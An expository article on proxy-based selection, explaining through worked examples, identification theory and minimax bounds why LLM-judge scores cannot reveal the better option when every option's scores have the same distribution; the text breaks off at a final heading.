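# Why proxy scores cannot identify the best option when every option has the same score distribution

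## Options, true outcomes and proxy scores

Proxy-based selection means choosing among several options by a proxy score, an easily obtained measurement used in place of the outcome the chooser wants. Firms pick chatbots and researchers rank language models this way, often using scores from another language model. Medical researchers do the same when they compare treatments by a blood marker because survival takes years to observe.

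If proxy scores follow the same distribution under every option while the true outcomes differ, the scores alone cannot show which option is best, however many are collected. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind in Theorem 3.5, for a manager choosing among service configurations such as chatbot variants or routing policies. For any rule that uses only scores, there is some case in which the rule picks a wrong configuration at least half the time.

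### Two assistants and a judge

Suppose a software company wants an automated assistant to answer its customers' support questions and has two candidates, A and B. Each candidate is an *option*, and K is the number of options, here 2. Statisticians who study bandit problems, where the goal is to learn by trial which of several choices gives the best results, call an option an *arm*. The company gives both assistants questions from the same pool of customer requests.

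The company wants answers that solve the customer's problem. A support expert can check an answer and rate how well it does this, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully solved). That rating is the *true outcome*, Y. Its mean over the questions that assistant k will face is θ_k, and the best option is the assistant with the highest θ_k. A true outcome observed for one answer is a *label*, which Ao and colleagues call an audit. Treating the expert's rating as the truth is an idealisation. Ao and colleagues make the same idealisation, but acknowledge that reviewers disagree with one another and may favour certain writing styles.

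The company also has a language model, the *judge*, read every answer and give it a *proxy score*, F, of 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. A score could take any value between 0 and 1, but using two values keeps the arithmetic short. An assistant's *proxy distribution* gives the probability that one of its answers receives each score. The judge gives a score of 1 to half of A's answers and half of B's, so the two proxy distributions are identical.

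The true outcome for a given score can still depend on who wrote the answer. An option's *link* is the distribution of its true outcome given the score. Say that A writes tersely and B writes long, polished answers. The expert rates A's answers 1.0 when the judge accepts them and 0.2 when the judge rejects them, because even the rejected ones contain something useful. The expert rates B's accepted answers 0.8, because the polish hides some mistakes, and its rejected answers 0. These four values come from the proof of Theorem 3.5.

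| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True outcome when the score is 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| True outcome when the score is 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean true outcome, θ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last row follows from the others, since θ_A = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and θ_B = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The *gap*, Δ, is the best option's mean true outcome minus a rival's, so Δ = 0.2. *Regret* is the best option's mean true outcome minus the chosen option's, so it is 0 if the company picks A and 0.2 if it picks B. Over a thousand customers, a regret of 0.2 is equivalent to losing 200 fully solved problems.

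A *world* is a complete specification of how scores and true outcomes are distributed for every option, and the company does not know which world it is in. The table describes one world. Swapping its two columns gives another, in which B is the better assistant and the judge's scores have the same distribution as before.

A *proxy-only rule* is any procedure that chooses an option without access to any true outcomes. One example is scoring a thousand answers from each assistant and choosing the assistant with the higher average. In the formulation of Ao and colleagues, the rule may also choose which assistant to try next after each score, take the customers' questions into account, make random choices and stop at any point.

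### The price of a label

A company that could label every answer would not need the judge, but expert reviews cost more than automatic scores. Ao and colleagues use example prices of $0.20 per review and $0.01 per score. At those prices, scoring 5,000 answers from each assistant would cost $100, and reviewing them would cost $2,000.

These prices are assumptions, and $0.20 is low for an expert review, since an expert paid $30 an hour would have to check an answer every 24 seconds. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a study of how far such judges can be corrected, puts the price difference at "orders of magnitude". A more expensive expert makes proxies more attractive but doesn't change the argument about their limits.

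Labelling is limited by reviewers' time as well as by money. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a call-centre supervisor may review a few dozen of the thousands of calls that the centre handles each day, and a content-moderation team may review a few hundred posts out of millions. A firm with hundreds of configurations to compare in a few weeks could not label enough cases to compare them all at any realistic price.

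### What the scores reveal and what they leave open

For every option, the mean true outcome splits into two parts:

θ_k = E[F | k] + E[Y − F | k]

E[· | k] is the mean over answers from option k. The identity only adds and subtracts F, so it holds for any proxy, even a poor one. The *residual*, Y − F, is the true outcome minus the proxy score for the same answer.

For assistant A, the residual is 0 on accepted answers (1.0 − 1) and 0.2 on rejected ones (0.2 − 0). Its mean is 0.1, so A's mean true outcome is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For B, the residual is −0.2 on accepted answers and 0 on rejected ones. Its mean is −0.1, so B's mean true outcome is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On average, the judge underrates A and overrates B by the same amount.

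The company can estimate the first term by averaging the judge's scores for each assistant, and with enough scores the average settles at 0.5. The second term, the mean residual, contains Y, which the company never observes without labels. If the company assumes nothing about how scores relate to true outcomes, the mean residual could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, because the mean score is 0.5 and true outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. θ_k could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1. A million scores would fix the first term to about three decimal places but would not narrow either range.

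Subtracting the identity for B from the identity for A gives the quantity on which the choice depends:

θ_A − θ_B = (E[F | A] − E[F | B]) + (E[Y − F | A] − E[Y − F | B])

When the proxy distributions are the same, the first bracket is zero and the second equals the entire gap. In the example, 0.2 = 0 + 0.2. The scores therefore cannot help compare the assistants, although they are quite informative about individual answers. Within each assistant's output, the average true outcome is 0.8 higher for accepted answers than for rejected ones.

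### Estimating a value and choosing the best

A proxy can be good enough for choosing the best option but not for estimating an option's value, or the reverse. To estimate θ_A, the company must find its value to within, say, 0.02, but to choose between A and B it needs only the sign of θ_A − θ_B. If the judge overrated both assistants by 0.1, both estimates would be wrong but the choice would still be right. Conversely, a perfect estimate of θ_A alone is not enough to choose, because θ_B might be above or below 0.6.

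Choosing the best option and measuring each option's accuracy also require different labels. In a revised version of their paper, Ao and colleagues took 385 customer queries from BANKING77, a public dataset, and had four combinations of model and prompt predict what each customer wanted. All four gave the same prediction on 338 of the queries. A label on one of those queries raises or lowers all four accuracies equally, so only labels on the other 47 can affect the choice. Measuring the accuracies themselves, which ranged from 85.97% to 94.81%, requires labels on the 338 as well. Choosing the second-best combination instead of the best would give a regret of 3.38 percentage points, the difference between their accuracies. Whether a regret of that size justifies more labels is a business decision, and it can be reasonable to settle for an option close to the best.

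### Noise, common bias and bias that differs by option

A judge can be unreliable in three ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies. A noisy score has random errors that vary from one answer to the next, and averaging more scores reduces them. A score with a common bias is too high or too low by the same amount for every option, so the estimates are wrong but the ranking is still correct. A score whose bias differs by option can reverse the ranking, or make the options look equal when the biases exactly offset the difference in their true outcomes. Collecting more scores then only increases confidence in a misleading result.

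*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that language-model judges give inconsistent verdicts across paraphrases and repeated runs. Averaging more scores reduces this noise. If scores split evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is 0.05 after 100 scores and 0.005 after 10,000.

Researchers can sometimes make a judge's bias apply equally to every option. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares several pipelines that look up documents and then write an answer from them. GPT-5.1 writes the answers in every pipeline and also judges them, so any bias it has toward its own writing should favour no pipeline over another. Other biases could still matter. For example, a pipeline that produces longer answers could score higher if the judge favours length. The paper also found that fine-grained rankings changed with the judging protocol, while the broad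 tiers stayed the same.

Bias that differs by option is harder to prevent through study design, since the options usually differ in the features that judges respond to. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge systematically favoured models from its own provider, and concluded that more comparisons under the same protocol would not remove the distortion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that judges' style preferences could disadvantage models whose training text contained less markdown, the markup used for headings and bullet points. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges ranked the same models on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn test conversations, and three different models came first. Judges that differed only in strictness would have ranked the models in the same order, so the disagreement over first place must come from either noise or model-specific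 bias. One case looks like bias, because Qwen tied for first in its own ranking and came last in the panel's consensus.

The evidence does not show that every judge has this fault. On a second benchmark in *CyclicJudge*, four of the five judges produced the same ordering (though judges that agree may share a bias). Among the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the preference for long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, and the paper recommends testing each judge for it. The paper also shows that pairwise comparisons alone are a poor test, because they perfectly confound an answer's quality with the judge's preference for its presentation. In 48 sets of real judgments, every assumed strength of that preference fitted the data equally well, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

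A correction learned on one option also can't be safely applied to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a calibration across the compared models can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. A milder error could occur with the two assistants. If the company labelled only A's answers, learned that accepted answers are worth 1.0 and rejected ones 0.2, and applied those values to B, it would estimate 0.6 for both assistants, although B's true figure is 0.4.

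### The difference from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a familiar account of how proxies can mislead. It holds that selecting or optimising on a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal. Suppose B's developer raised the assistant's acceptance rate from 50% to 90% by training it to produce answers the judge accepts. Part of the gain would probably come from longer and more confident answers that help nobody, and the average true worth of an accepted answer would fall.

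In the company's problem, neither developer has trained against the judge, and the company has not searched through hundreds of candidates for the highest scorer. The links of A and B differed from the start because the assistants write differently and the judge responds to how they write. A developer who fears Goodhart's law can optimise less or stop earlier, but that does not help the company, which has two assistants that were never optimised against the judge and an acceptance rate of 50% for each.

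## When the same scores fit opposite rankings

Both assistants have a 50% acceptance rate, so the company's records are consistent with either one being better. Economists met the same difficulty early in the twentieth century and later named it the identification problem. A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price, but market records contain only the prices and amounts of actual sales, and each of those points also lies on the supply curve. One of the first cases involved pig iron. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits the economist Philip Wright with pointing out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More sales records of the same kind would not have separated the two curves.

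### What identification means

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split statistical inference into two steps. An investigator first infers the probability distribution that produced the observations, then infers the behaviour behind that distribution. In the company's case, the first step is to infer each assistant's proxy distribution from its scores, and the second is to infer θ_A and θ_B from those distributions. Collecting more scores does not help with the second step.

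*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) gives the general definitions. A *structure* is a full account of how the hidden and observed quantities arise, and corresponds to a world here. A *model* is the set of structures that the investigator considers possible. Two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution of the observed variables. The model *identifies* a quantity in a given structure if the quantity has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) states the same condition for any function of the unknown parameters. The company cares about one such function, the ranking, which is the sign of θ_A − θ_B. If A is ahead in every world that fits the scores, the scores identify the ranking, even if those worlds have different values of θ_A and θ_B.

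We can prove that scores do not identify the ranking by finding two worlds that the company considers possible and that have different best options but produce the same distribution of everything the company can see.

An unidentified ranking differs from an imprecisely estimated one, which the company can resolve by collecting more scores. Suppose another pair of assistants, C and D, have acceptance rates of 51% and 49%, and the company knows that their accepted answers are fully correct and their rejected answers useless. Then θ_C is 0.51 and θ_D is 0.49. After 100 scores from each assistant, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is about 0.07, more than three times the true difference, so the company could easily choose D. After 50,000 scores from each, the standard error is about 0.003 and a mistake is very unlikely.

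Collecting 50,000 scores from each of A and B would establish with the same precision that their acceptance rates are equal, but not which option is better. A confidence interval for the difference in scores would narrow around zero, but the ranking depends on the difference in actual outcomes, which that interval does not estimate.

By Lewbel's test, a quantity is identified if knowing the whole population that the data come from would tell us its value. A quantity that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning no estimator that settles on the true value as the sample grows. Identified quantities usually do have one, and Deistler and Seifert (1978), in *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models*, give conditions under which identifiability and consistent estimability coincide almost everywhere. The economist Charles Manski, who has spent much of his career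 on problems where identification fails, argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that these problems are often the main difficulty in empirical research, ahead of sampling error. He connects them to what philosophers call underdetermination, where conflicting theories fit all the available evidence.

### Two worlds with the same score history

Ao and colleagues prove Theorem 3.5 using the two assistants' values and the same values swapped. The table shows the two worlds side by side.

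| | A-best world: A | A-best world: B | B-best world: A | B-best world: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True outcome when the score is 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True outcome when the score is 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean true outcome, θ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without labels, the company can learn only the row of score probabilities, and that row is the same in both worlds.

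A proxy-only rule can react to early scores and stop at any point, so the proof has to cover the whole *history*, meaning which assistant answered at each step and what score the answer received. For example, one rule picks its first assistant by a coin toss, stays with an assistant after a score of 1, switches after a score of 0, and after three scores chooses the assistant it tried last. Here is one history this rule can produce, with the true outcomes that the company never sees.

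| Step | Probability, A-best world | Probability, B-best world | Hidden outcome, A-best world | Hidden outcome, B-best world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin toss picks A | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| A's answer scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The rule stays with A | 1 | 1 | | |
| A's next answer scores 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The rule switches to B | 1 | 1 | | |
| B's answer scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
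| The rule stops and chooses B | 1 | 1 | | |
| Whole history | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | | |

The history that leads to choosing B is equally likely whether A or B is best, but the choice is right only if B is best.

The same multiplication works for any rule and any history of n scores:

P(history) = r₁ × ½ × r₂ × ½ × … × rₙ × ½ × s

Here r₁ is the probability that the rule starts with the assistant named in the history. Each later r is the probability that the rule continues and tries the assistant named at that step, given the record so far, and s is the probability that it then stops and makes the choice it makes. The argument goes factor by factor:

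1. r₁ is the same in both worlds, because the rule has seen nothing yet.
2. The first score has probability ½, whichever assistant answered and whichever world is the real one.
3. r₂ depends only on the first assistant and its score, which are part of the history, so r₂ is also the same in both worlds.
4. Each later score again has probability ½, and each later r and the final s depend only on the record up to that point.

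No factor in a history's probability contains a true outcome, so every finite history has the same probability in both worlds. Adding the probabilities of the histories that end with the choice of A gives the same total, p, in both worlds. The rule is right with probability p in the A-best world and 1 − p in the B-best world, so its error probability is at least one half in one of the two worlds. In their revised version, Ao and colleagues add a sentence to the proof stating that adaptive choices and random stopping do not affect the equality of the history probabilities.

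The factor ½ in the formula depends on the theorem's condition that each question is an independent draw from the same pool. The theorem also allows the pair of worlds to depend on the rule, but the proof uses the same two worlds for every proxy-only rule. Rules differ only in which of the two worlds they do badly in.

### What the shared score distribution does

The construction contains two equalities. First, each assistant's scores have the same distribution in the A-best world as in the B-best world, as observational equivalence requires. Second, within each world, A's scores have the same distribution as B's. Swapping the two assistants therefore leaves every score probability unchanged, so the swap can't be detected from the scores.

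Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90% of A's answers and 10% of B's. Swapping the assistants would change A's acceptance rate to 10% and B's to 90%, and the company would notice after a few dozen scores. But if the link between scores and quality is unrestricted, another pair of worlds with opposite rankings can fit the same scores.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of score 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
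| A-best world: true outcome for score 1, score 0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| A-best world: mean true outcome | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| B-best world: true outcome for score 1, score 0 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| B-best world: mean true outcome | 0.38 | 0.55 |

B is the same in both worlds, and only A's link changes. In each world, each assistant's accepted answers are better than its rejected ones, so the example doesn't need a perverse judge. The judge in the B-best world is just far too lenient toward A. Equal score distributions are therefore not necessary for the failure. Theorem 3.5 assumes only that each option's scores and true outcomes may have any joint distribution, and equal score distributions appear in its proof but not in its statement.

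*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) describes a related result for treatments such as schooling or criminal sentences. Researchers see each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. Without assumptions about how people came to receive their treatments, the records are always compatible with all treatments having the same distribution of outcomes, so researchers cannot use them to show that one treatment is better. Random assignment solves that problem. The company already has the equivalent of random assignment, because both assistants answer questions from the same pool, but from this it can learn only how the choice of assistant affects the scores.

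Manski also recommends treating identification as a matter of degree. Data that do not determine a quantity exactly may still limit it to a range, which he calls partial identification. If 20% of outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 are missing and the rest average 0.7, the overall mean must lie between 0.56 and 0.76. Under a proxy-only rule, all the outcomes are missing, so if the link between scores and outcomes is unrestricted, the gap θ_A − θ_B could be anything from −1 to 1.

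Equal score distributions matter once the company rules out some worlds. Suppose it is confident that the judge's average error for any assistant is at most 0.1 in either direction. If the acceptance rates are 90% for A and 10% for B, then θ_A is at least 0.8 and θ_B is at most 0.2, so A is better in every remaining world. If both rates are 50%, both worlds from the proof remain possible, because their average errors are exactly 0.1 in size.

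Tied scores cannot identify the better option under any assumption that treats the options alike, meaning that if it allows a possible world, it also allows the same world with the options swapped. If the true outcomes differ in one allowed world, the swapped world produces the same tied scores but the opposite ranking. Preferring simpler explanations does not help, because the two worlds differ only by the swap and are therefore equally simple. Manski (2026) also doubts that there is any serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. To break the tie without labels, the company needs information that distinguishes A from B, for example that this judge overrates long answers and that B writes them.

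Equal score distributions are not sufficient for the failure either. Suppose the link is common to all options, so that a given score means the same thing whichever assistant wrote the answer. Then

θ_k = Σ_f P(F = f | k) × E[Y | F = f]

where the sum runs over the possible scores f. Only the first factor depends on k. If two options have the same score distribution, they have the same mean true outcome, even if nobody knows what the scores are worth. With accepted answers worth 0.9 and rejected ones 0.3, for example, both assistants would have a mean of 0.6 and neither choice would be a mistake.

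Assuming a common link treats the options alike but still removes the problem, because it rules out every case in which options have the same score distribution but different outcomes. That convenience does not justify the assumption. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote in 1950 that a model should be based on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and perhaps on simplicity, but never on the wish to identify whatever the researcher happens to be interested in. Whether a company can defend a common link depends on its judge and its options.

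### The same pass rate from different error rates

Many evaluators describe a judge by its error rates instead of by what its scores are worth. Let the true outcome be either 1, the problem is solved, or 0, it is not, so that θ is the assistant's success rate. The judge's *true-positive rate*, t, is the share of successful answers that it passes. Its *false-positive rate*, u, is the share of failed answers that it passes. The pass rate, q, is then

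q = θt + (1 − θ)u

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, θ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True-positive rate, t | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| False-positive rate, u | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Passed and successful, θt | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Passed but failed, (1 − θ)u | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Pass rate, q | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge is more lenient with B, passing a larger share of both its good and bad answers, and this exactly offsets B's lower success rate. Swapping the columns leaves the pass rates the same but makes B the better option.

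Error rates give the probability of a score given the true outcome, and the link gives the distribution of the true outcome given the score. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Of A's passed answers, 0.42 / 0.50 = 84% are successful, and of its rejected answers, 0.18 / 0.50 = 36% are. For B, the figures are 64% and 16%. As in the first example, a passed answer is less likely to be successful if it comes from B.

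The judge separates good answers from bad equally well for both assistants, since t − u is 0.5 in each column. But with a pass rate of 0.5 and t − u fixed at 0.5, every success rate θ from 0 to 1 is still possible, with t = 1 − θ/2 and u = (1 − θ)/2. For example, the success rate could be 0.99 if the judge passes 50.5% of good answers and 0.5% of bad ones, or 0.01 if it passes 99.5% of good answers and 49.5% of bad ones. Knowing how well a judge discriminates therefore doesn't determine the ranking if we don't know how lenient it is towards each option.

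The formula has three unknowns for each assistant and the scores supply only one number, so we would expect some failure to identify the unknowns. Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) gives a general check that goes beyond counting unknowns. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the parameters. The parameters are locally identified if no other values nearby produce the same distribution. Under mild regularity conditions, this is true exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular, meaning it has an inverse.

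For one pass-or-fail score, the matrix is

I = v vᵀ / (q(1 − q)), with v = (t − u, θ, 1 − θ)

The three entries of v are the rates at which q changes with θ, t and u. For A, v is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). The matrix is built from v alone, so it has rank 1, and a 3 × 3 matrix needs rank 3 to have an inverse. Collecting n independent scores multiplies the matrix by n but leaves its rank at 1. Other parameter values arbitrarily close to A's must therefore give the same pass rate. For example, raising the success rate from 0.60 to 0.61 and lowering the true-positive rate from 0.70 to about 0.692 keeps the pass rate at 0.50.

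Rothenberg's check applies to the parameters as a whole, so the ranking could still be identified even when the parameters are not. The swapped columns in the table rule this out, because they fit the same scores with opposite rankings.

### When the chooser also sees the prompt

Whether two worlds are observationally equivalent depends on what the chooser can observe. Lewbel's definition starts from everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. If the company records more than the scores, it may be able to distinguish worlds that were equivalent when it had only the scores.

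Suppose the company also records the question, or prompt, behind each answer. Half of the questions are about billing and half about technical faults. The judge accepts 80% of A's billing answers and 20% of its technical answers. For B, the figures are 20% and 80%. Both assistants still have a 50% acceptance rate overall, but the company would now see a swap, because A's acceptance rate on billing questions would fall from 80% to 20%. The swap stays invisible only if the two options have the same score distribution *given the prompt*, for every kind of prompt that occurs.

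Recording the topic still does not reveal which assistant is better. Suppose each assistant has the same link as before on both topics, so A is still better. If we exchange only the links, the ranking reverses, but the acceptance rate for every combination of assistant and topic stays the same. Recording the topic lets us detect a complete swap of the assistants, but when the link is unrestricted, other worlds with the same acceptance rates remain possible.

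The rules covered by Theorem 3.5 can use the prompt. The published proof makes the prompt constant, as if every customer asked the same question, so the prompt carries no information. The result also holds when prompts vary, because the same construction works for each prompt. For every question, each assistant's answer can score 0 or 1 with probability one half, with scores linked to true outcomes as in the table of two worlds. The questions then don't help the chooser, however much they vary. The revised version by Ao and colleagues allows for this explicitly by specifying, for each option, the joint distribution of score and true outcome given the prompt.

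The condition is stricter when nothing is random once the question is fixed, as when an assistant always answers a question the same way and the judge always gives that answer the same score. Two options then have the same score distribution given the prompt only if their scores match on every question. The two-world construction still works if the judge accepts both assistants' answers on half of the questions and rejects both on the other half.

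Theorem 3.5 covers only rules that use the option, the prompt and the score, so it does not apply to a chooser who also looks at the answers themselves. Software that measured answer length, for example, would detect a swap of the terse and wordy assistants. But exchanging only the links would leave the lengths unchanged, so length can settle the ranking only when combined with some knowledge of how it relates to quality. An expert who reads an answer and judges whether it is correct produces a label.

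### When both options answer the same questions

Evaluators often give every option the same questions and count how often each option receives the higher score. Suppose the judge scores answers 1, 2 or 3, and the questions fall into three equally common types.

| Question type | A's score | B's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 3 | B |
| Billing | 2 | 1 | A |
| Technical | 3 | 2 | A |

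Each assistant receives each score a third of the time, so the two proxy distributions are identical. A nevertheless wins two comparisons in three. The averages are equal, at 2, because A wins twice by one point and loses once by two. (Subtracting 1 from each score and dividing by 2 would put the scores on the scale from 0 to 1 and change none of this.)

If the options were swapped, A would win only one comparison in three, so a company that keeps the paired scores can detect the swap. A swap is undetectable in paired data only if it leaves the joint distribution of the two scores unchanged. This is a stronger condition than both options having the same score distribution.

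A's win rate is evidence about true outcomes only if the link between scores and outcomes is restricted in some way. Suppose scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to true outcomes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for A and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for B. The mean outcomes are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is better. If the two sets of outcomes are swapped, B is better, but every pair of scores is unchanged and A still wins two comparisons in three.

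With a common link, A and B must have the same mean true outcome, because the formula for θ_k contains only an option's own score distribution, and theirs are identical. For example, if scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to true outcomes of 0, 0.5 and 1, A gives the better answer to two thirds of the questions, yet both assistants average 0.5. In this case, the win rate measures the share of customers whom A would serve better. A company that cares about that share should define the best option by it from the start, since the win rate and the mean can favour different options.

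When every answer either solves the problem or does not, the two targets give the same ranking, because the share of questions that only A solves, minus the share that only B solves, equals θ_A − θ_B. To use this identity with a judge's scores, the company would have to assume that the judge's preferences match the true differences, at least on balance, and it cannot confirm that from unlabelled scores.

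Ao and colleagues take up shared questions in their revised version, where a single label can score every configuration's output, as in the BANKING77 comparison. Their algorithm works with a finite list of candidate worlds, and Assumption 4 requires that any two with different best configurations can be told apart. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero exactly when two distributions are the same. For some set of configurations that the company can run together, the following sum must be positive:

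(divergence between what is visible before labelling) + p × (average divergence between the labels, given what is visible)

Here p is the lowest probability with which the company buys a label. The data visible before labelling include the prompts, the outputs and the paired scores. If p were zero, the company might never buy a label, and only the first term would remain. That term is zero for any two worlds that can't be told apart without labels, so the assumption would fail. With a positive p, labels can distinguish two worlds that produce identical scores.

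### When only the average scores match

Reports on language-model judges often give one average score per option, but two options can have the same average and very different distributions. If a judge gives every answer from A a score of 0.5 and gives B's answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, both options average 0.5. Anyone who looked at the individual scores would notice if A and B were swapped.

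Two assistants with the same average score can have different average true outcomes, even when the link between score and true outcome is the same for both. Suppose an answer that scores 0 is worth 0 and an answer that scores 1 is worth 1. B's mean true outcome is then 0.5, while A's is whatever a score of 0.5 is worth. If a middling answer solves most of the customer's problem and is worth 0.8, A is better by 0.3. If it leaves out the step that matters and is worth 0.2, B is better by 0.3. Higher scores mean better answers in both cases, but the scores fit either ranking because the company does not know the link's shape.

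If the company knew what a score of 0.5 was worth, it could choose using the full distributions, but the averages alone would not be enough unless the common link was a straight line. With a straight line, each extra point of score is worth the same amount anywhere on the scale. The mean true outcome is then a + b × (average score), with the same a and b for every option, so options with equal average scores have equal mean true outcomes.

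If a judge only accepts or rejects, two options with the same average score must have the same score distribution. An average of 0.5, for example, means that half the scores are 1 and half are 0. With finer scales, equal averages can come from different distributions, and a company that has stored only the average score for each option cannot tell whether they did.

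## The smallest error a proxy-only rule can guarantee

No record of scores can distinguish the A-best world from the B-best world, but a company without labels might still want a rule that limits its error in both. The best guarantee any rule can offer is the *minimax error*, the lowest worst-case probability of a wrong choice that any rule can achieve over a set of worlds. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) credits the statistician Abraham Wald with pioneering this way of measuring a problem's difficulty in 1945. Finding the minimax error requires proving that no rule can have a worst-case error below some value, and giving an example of a rule that achieves that value.

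### The floor for two options

A proxy-only rule chooses A with the same probability, p, in both worlds. It therefore errs with probability 1 − p in the world where A is best and p in the world where B is best. These probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½. For example, a rule with p = 0.7 errs 30% of the time when A is best and 70% of the time when B is best.

Tossing a coin ignores the scores and gives p = ½, so its error is exactly ½ in both worlds and in every other two-option world where the means differ. The smallest error a proxy-only rule can guarantee, called the minimax error, is therefore ½. Ao and colleagues state this result in terms of *δ-correctness*. A rule is δ-correct if it picks the best option with probability at least 1 − δ in every world considered, and no proxy-only rule is δ-correct for any δ below ½.

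Multiplying the probabilities along a history showed that p is the same in both worlds when scores are 0 or 1. Induction over rounds extends this to any scoring scale, as long as each option has the same score distribution in both worlds. Before the first round, the history is empty, so it is the same in both. If the history after n rounds has the same distribution in both worlds, so does the rule's next decision, because it depends only on that history and perhaps some random numbers. The next score then comes from the same distribution in both worlds, so the history after n + 1 rounds also has the same distribution in both.

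For every n, the probability that the rule stops after exactly n rounds and chooses A is the same in both worlds. Adding these probabilities over all n gives p, the total probability of choosing A, so p is also the same in both worlds. The argument holds however many scores the rule collects before stopping. An infinite record would not help either, because the probabilities of its finite stretches determine its distribution, and those are the same in both worlds. A rule that sometimes never stops does worse, since it then chooses nothing.

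The same two worlds work against every rule, so they can be specified before the company's statistician chooses one. Many problems with adaptive data are less simple. Chen and colleagues point out that some recent proofs must choose the hard-to-distinguish alternative to suit the algorithm. For instance, an algorithm that rarely tries an option is slow to detect a change in it. With an exact tie, every option is equally uninformative, so the proof can use the same alternative for every algorithm.

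### More than two options

With K options, we can use K worlds and let each option be the best in one of them. The best option has assistant A's link, with a mean true outcome of 0.6, and every other option has assistant B's, with a mean of 0.4. All the options have a 50% acceptance rate in every world. For four options, the worlds look like this:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Probability of a right choice |
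|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | p₁ |
| World 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | p₂ |
| World 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | p₃ |
| World 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | p₄ |

Here p_k is the probability that the rule chooses option k. By the same induction, p_k is the same in every world. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than ¼. In the world where that option is best, the rule errs at least 75% of the time. For K options, the smallest p_k is at most 1/K, so the rule's worst-case error is at least 1 − 1/K.

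Choosing uniformly at random achieves this lower bound, because it picks the best option with probability 1/K whichever option that is, or with higher probability if several tie for best. The minimax error is therefore exactly 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two options, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Theorem 3.5 gives a bound of ½ for any number of options, which is correct but understates the minimax error when there are more than two.

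The relevant K is the number of options that could still be best, which may be smaller than the number on the list. If earlier labelled trials have ruled out all but two of a hundred chatbots, the floor is ½, and the company can reach it by tossing a coin between the remaining two.

### How much a wrong choice costs

The error floor is ½ regardless of the gap between the two assistants' mean true outcomes. It is the same for means of 0.501 and 0.499 as for means of 0.6 and 0.4, although few companies would mind choosing the wrong assistant in the first case. Regret takes the size of the gap into account.

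In the published pair of worlds, a wrong choice has a regret of Δ = 0.2. If a rule picks A with probability p, its expected regret is 0.2 × (1 − p) in the A-best world and 0.2 × p in the B-best world. The larger of the two is at least Δ/2 = 0.1, or 100 fewer fully solved problems per thousand customers. The rotated worlds for K options raise this minimum to Δ(1 − 1/K), which is 0.15 for four options with the same gap.

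If true outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the link is unrestricted, the worlds can differ much more. Every answer from the best option could be worth 1 and every answer from the others 0, whatever the judge's score. The gap would then be 1, and the regret floor would be 1 − 1/K. Random choice also reaches this floor. If the best option's mean is m, the average over all K options is at least m/K, so the expected regret of a random choice is at most m − m/K, which is no more than 1 − 1/K.

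In those worlds, the scores are worthless even for judging individual answers, but requiring higher scores to mean better answers within each option barely lowers the regret floor. Suppose the better of two assistants produces accepted answers worth 1 and rejected answers worth 0.98, while the other produces accepted answers worth 0.02 and rejected answers worth 0. With acceptance rates of 50%, their means are 0.99 and 0.01, and the regret floor is 0.49 instead of 0.50. To lower it substantially, the company needs a limit on how much the judge's average error can differ between options.

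### Le Cam's bound

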